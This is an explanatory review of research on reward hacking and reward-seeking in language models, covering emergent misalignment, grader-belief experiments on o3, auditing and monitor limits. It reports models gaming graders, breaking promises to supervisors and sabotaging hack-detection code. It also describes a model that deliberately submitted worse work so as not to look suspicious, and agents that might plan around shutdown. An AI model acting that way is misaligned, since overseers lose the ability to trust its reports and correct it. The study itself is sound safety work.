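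The documents a model is trained on before reinforcement learning can have a lasting effect. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models at Anthropic on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers present these results as preliminary.

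### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that learning to exploit one kind of test can have effects beyond that kind of task. The researchers took a pretrained Anthropic model, taught it about possible hacks through documents or a prompt, and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. The model learned to hack, as they had expected.

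It also started misbehaving in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own project, in about 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the code for detecting reward hacking. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

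After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three measures were each effective: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting.

Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked almost all the time. A possible explanation is that rewarding a hack teaches the model to disobey when its instructions forbid the hack, but not when they permit it, as inoculation prompting does. Developers still have to remove the hacking before they can use such a model for real work.

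*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same spread from hacking to other misaligned behaviour in several open models. One of the worst cases was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about hacks from documents. As in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the researchers gave the models knowledge of the hacks. This makes the hacking start sooner than it might in normal training, so neither experiment measures how often such misalignment would arise by itself.

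### Cheating without aiming at the reward, and the reverse

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) why reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. The CoastRunners boat circled for points without any concept of a reward, so it was reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A coding model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considered writing the expected test results directly into its program, but solved the problem properly because it concluded that a grader would probably catch this.

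A count of cheating can't detect the coding model's motive, because its behaviour is exactly what the user wanted.

Some models do write out reasoning of this kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

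Written reasoning isn't a reliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure whether changing the belief changes the behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

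Højmark and colleagues changed the belief through training instead. They wrote many fictional news articles, academic papers and textbook passages that treated a false claim as fact, and trained the model further on them. In a simple case, the documents described graders as rewarding *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in Python, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring ordinary loops. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that mentioned neither preference.

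*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the result as

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them.

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is positive, at 50 percentage points, as expected if the model follows the grader. If it followed the leadership, the gap would be negative. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more often and the gap would be close to zero.

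The researchers applied this to several versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities, before any safety training. They tested three features of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, the gap stayed fairly flat. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

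### The broken promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
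|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to this 87% rate before the researchers trained it on any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise in 91% of attempts, even though the same documents implied that the leadership preferred completion. A model that cared mainly about its developers' wishes should have broken the promise more often.

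After training on either set of documents, the early version broke the promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any text about honesty and promises makes both more prominent, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so even the 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but repeating the training on documents might change the figures. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

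These versions of o3 didn't go through the safety training that OpenAI gave the released product. The results show what reinforcement learning for capabilities did to one model, but not how much of the effect safety training would have removed, or whether it would only have taught the model that graders reward honesty.

### Does the method measure what it claims to?

The researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed the largest gap for the authority it had learned to favour.

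They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The average gap was 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b hacker, up from 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a hacker based on Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly. The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can already be somewhat sensitive to graders.

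Using a monitor that reads the network's internal activity, Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the shorter account. A model might be aware of a grader without changing its behavior to win the grader's approval.

A model might seek reward because it values approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it avoid modification and pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards while a grader is present, though they would behave differently once grading stopped.

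Auditors can sometimes find such an aim after a model has learned it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a test case at Anthropic by teaching a model about errors in RLHF reward models and then training it to exploit them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three identified its hidden objective. The researchers had trained the objective in deliberately and it was fairly distinctive, so one that emerged gradually might be harder to find.

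### The failed replication on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This is one person's project from a training course, but the code, documents and all outputs are public, so others can check it. Outsiders can't check the o3 experiment in the same way, because OpenAI hasn't released those versions of the model.

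The two models had very different training.

| | o3 experiment | Olmo 3 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Several, from early to late in one run | Before and after RLVR |
| Aim of the training | Capabilities only, without safety training | A general reasoning or chat model |
| Before RLVR | Not published in detail | Imitation of other models' answers, then training on preferences |
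| Size | Not published | At most 32 billion parameters |

The order of the stages may matter. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* explains that the developers began post-training by having the model imitate answers from leading open and closed models. Much of Olmo's reasoning skill could therefore have come from imitation, leaving less for RLVR to change. A small model may also know too little about graders for its beliefs about them to guide its behaviour.

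The kind of reward is another possible explanation. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its reward more than doubled its grader gap. If Olmo's training problems offered few profitable hacks, doing the task and pleasing the grader would have required the same behaviour, and training would not have favoured attention to the grader. If o3 met more situations where the two differed, it could have learned to distinguish them. The published evidence doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit with the Olmo model that became misaligned after researchers taught it to hack.

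A negative result might also mean that the documents changed what the model could recite but not what it acted on. The replication does rule out the idea that any amount of RLVR on any model produces a large grader gap.

### Could users correct the reward as they go?

Silver and Sutton would train agents on measured results and adjust the reward according to users' satisfaction, to "identify and correct any misalignment". Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such agents may become very powerful but thinks the plan would fail.

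He starts with what the reward would literally favour. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could raise its score by forcing the user to exercise for ever, drugging them to sleep, or attaching their step counter to a paint shaker. These examples assume an agent with far more power over its surroundings than a fitness app has. If a weak agent took the step counter, the user would notice and complain, and the reward would change.

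Byrnes accepts that, for now, developers can correct an agent by trial and error. They train it, watch what it does, turn it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward or the environment, as they would with the CoastRunners boat. But he objects that an agent good enough at planning would plan around the developers' intervention as it would any other obstacle. It might behave well until they could no longer turn it off.

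He also worries about agents whose reward is correct. An agent that plans ahead uses its learned value function to choose between plans, because the real reward arrives only after it acts. AlphaGo Zero's value network was corrected by training on the results of finished games, and losing a game did no lasting damage. But if an agent wrongly values a plan to copy itself to another computer or to rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

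The learned values can even work against the reward. Byrnes points to people who refuse an addictive drug, though it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people who are already addicted take medicines that block the reward. We approve when people do this, but a developer who chose a reward to control an agent would have less reason to approve if the agent avoided or blocked that reward.

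Byrnes treats language models as a partial exception. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, since a model that reads kind replies learns to write them. He therefore thinks that kindness in today's chatbots is some evidence of a good disposition, although he sees callous behaviour increasing as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would not pick up kindness in this way, and he says that nobody knows how to write a reward that makes an agent care about people.

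Much of the disagreement is about whether corrections can keep up with the agent. If satisfaction reports are honest and frequent and the harm is reversible, Silver and Sutton's adjustment should remove many bad rewards. But satisfaction is also a score, and the agent can influence the person who gives it. The GPT-4o update shows how easily a model can learn to please users instead of helping them, even without a long-term plan. The o3 results give some support to Byrnes's view of the trend, since the late version moved towards satisfying the grader and away from satisfying its developers, but they don't show a model planning to resist correction.

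### Is cheating narrow, detectable and falling?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human preferences, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Taking over would require much more capability than gaming a test, and a goal that extends beyond the test.

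The best argument against this worry is that the most capable models now cheat less. Forkast reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. OpenAI then ran Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than one in 100 runs of Gray Swan's test.

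So capability and cheating don't have to rise together, and a determined developer can make a model cheat less often. Models can also be bad at gaming tests. Forkast describes an Apollo Research evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test was measuring. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, it was completely wrong, and so it adopted strategies that didn't help it.

A low measured rate of cheating can also mean that most of the cheating goes undetected. Suppose a model can use two hacks that each pass the tests 90% of the time, and a monitor catches 90% of the uses of one and 10% of the uses of the other. If caught hacks receive no reward, the average reward is 0.09 for the easily detected hack and 0.81 for the other. If honest attempts average 0.25, training removes the easily detected hack and reinforces the other. If the model then used that hack in half of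 its attempts, the measured cheating rate would be only 5%.

Developers can reduce this danger by using some monitors only for measurement, not for training. They also need records they can understand. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studies why models' written reasoning sometimes turns into strange or apparently meaningless language. A checkable reward depends on the answer, so reasoning in a private shorthand gets the same reward as reasoning in plain English if both lead to the same answer. Koller proves that RLVR allows unlimited drift of this kind, while supervised fine-tuning doesn't.

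In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that their base models could not do. Those are the tasks where reinforcement learning adds the most, so reasoning may become harder to read just as models become more capable. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. Readable reasoning might be worth a small loss of performance, but a company competing with others would have to be willing to accept that loss.

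A low cheating rate also doesn't show why the model behaves well. Meinke's careful coding model would score perfectly on Gray Swan's test if it expected to be caught. Further training against bad behaviour may only make such a model better at predicting what graders punish. Højmark and colleagues' method can check for this, because a model that is honest only because it expects the grader to reward honesty should start to cheat once it comes to believe, from documents, that the grader rewards cheating. They recommend testing versions saved during training, before safety training has taught the model what the right answer looks like.
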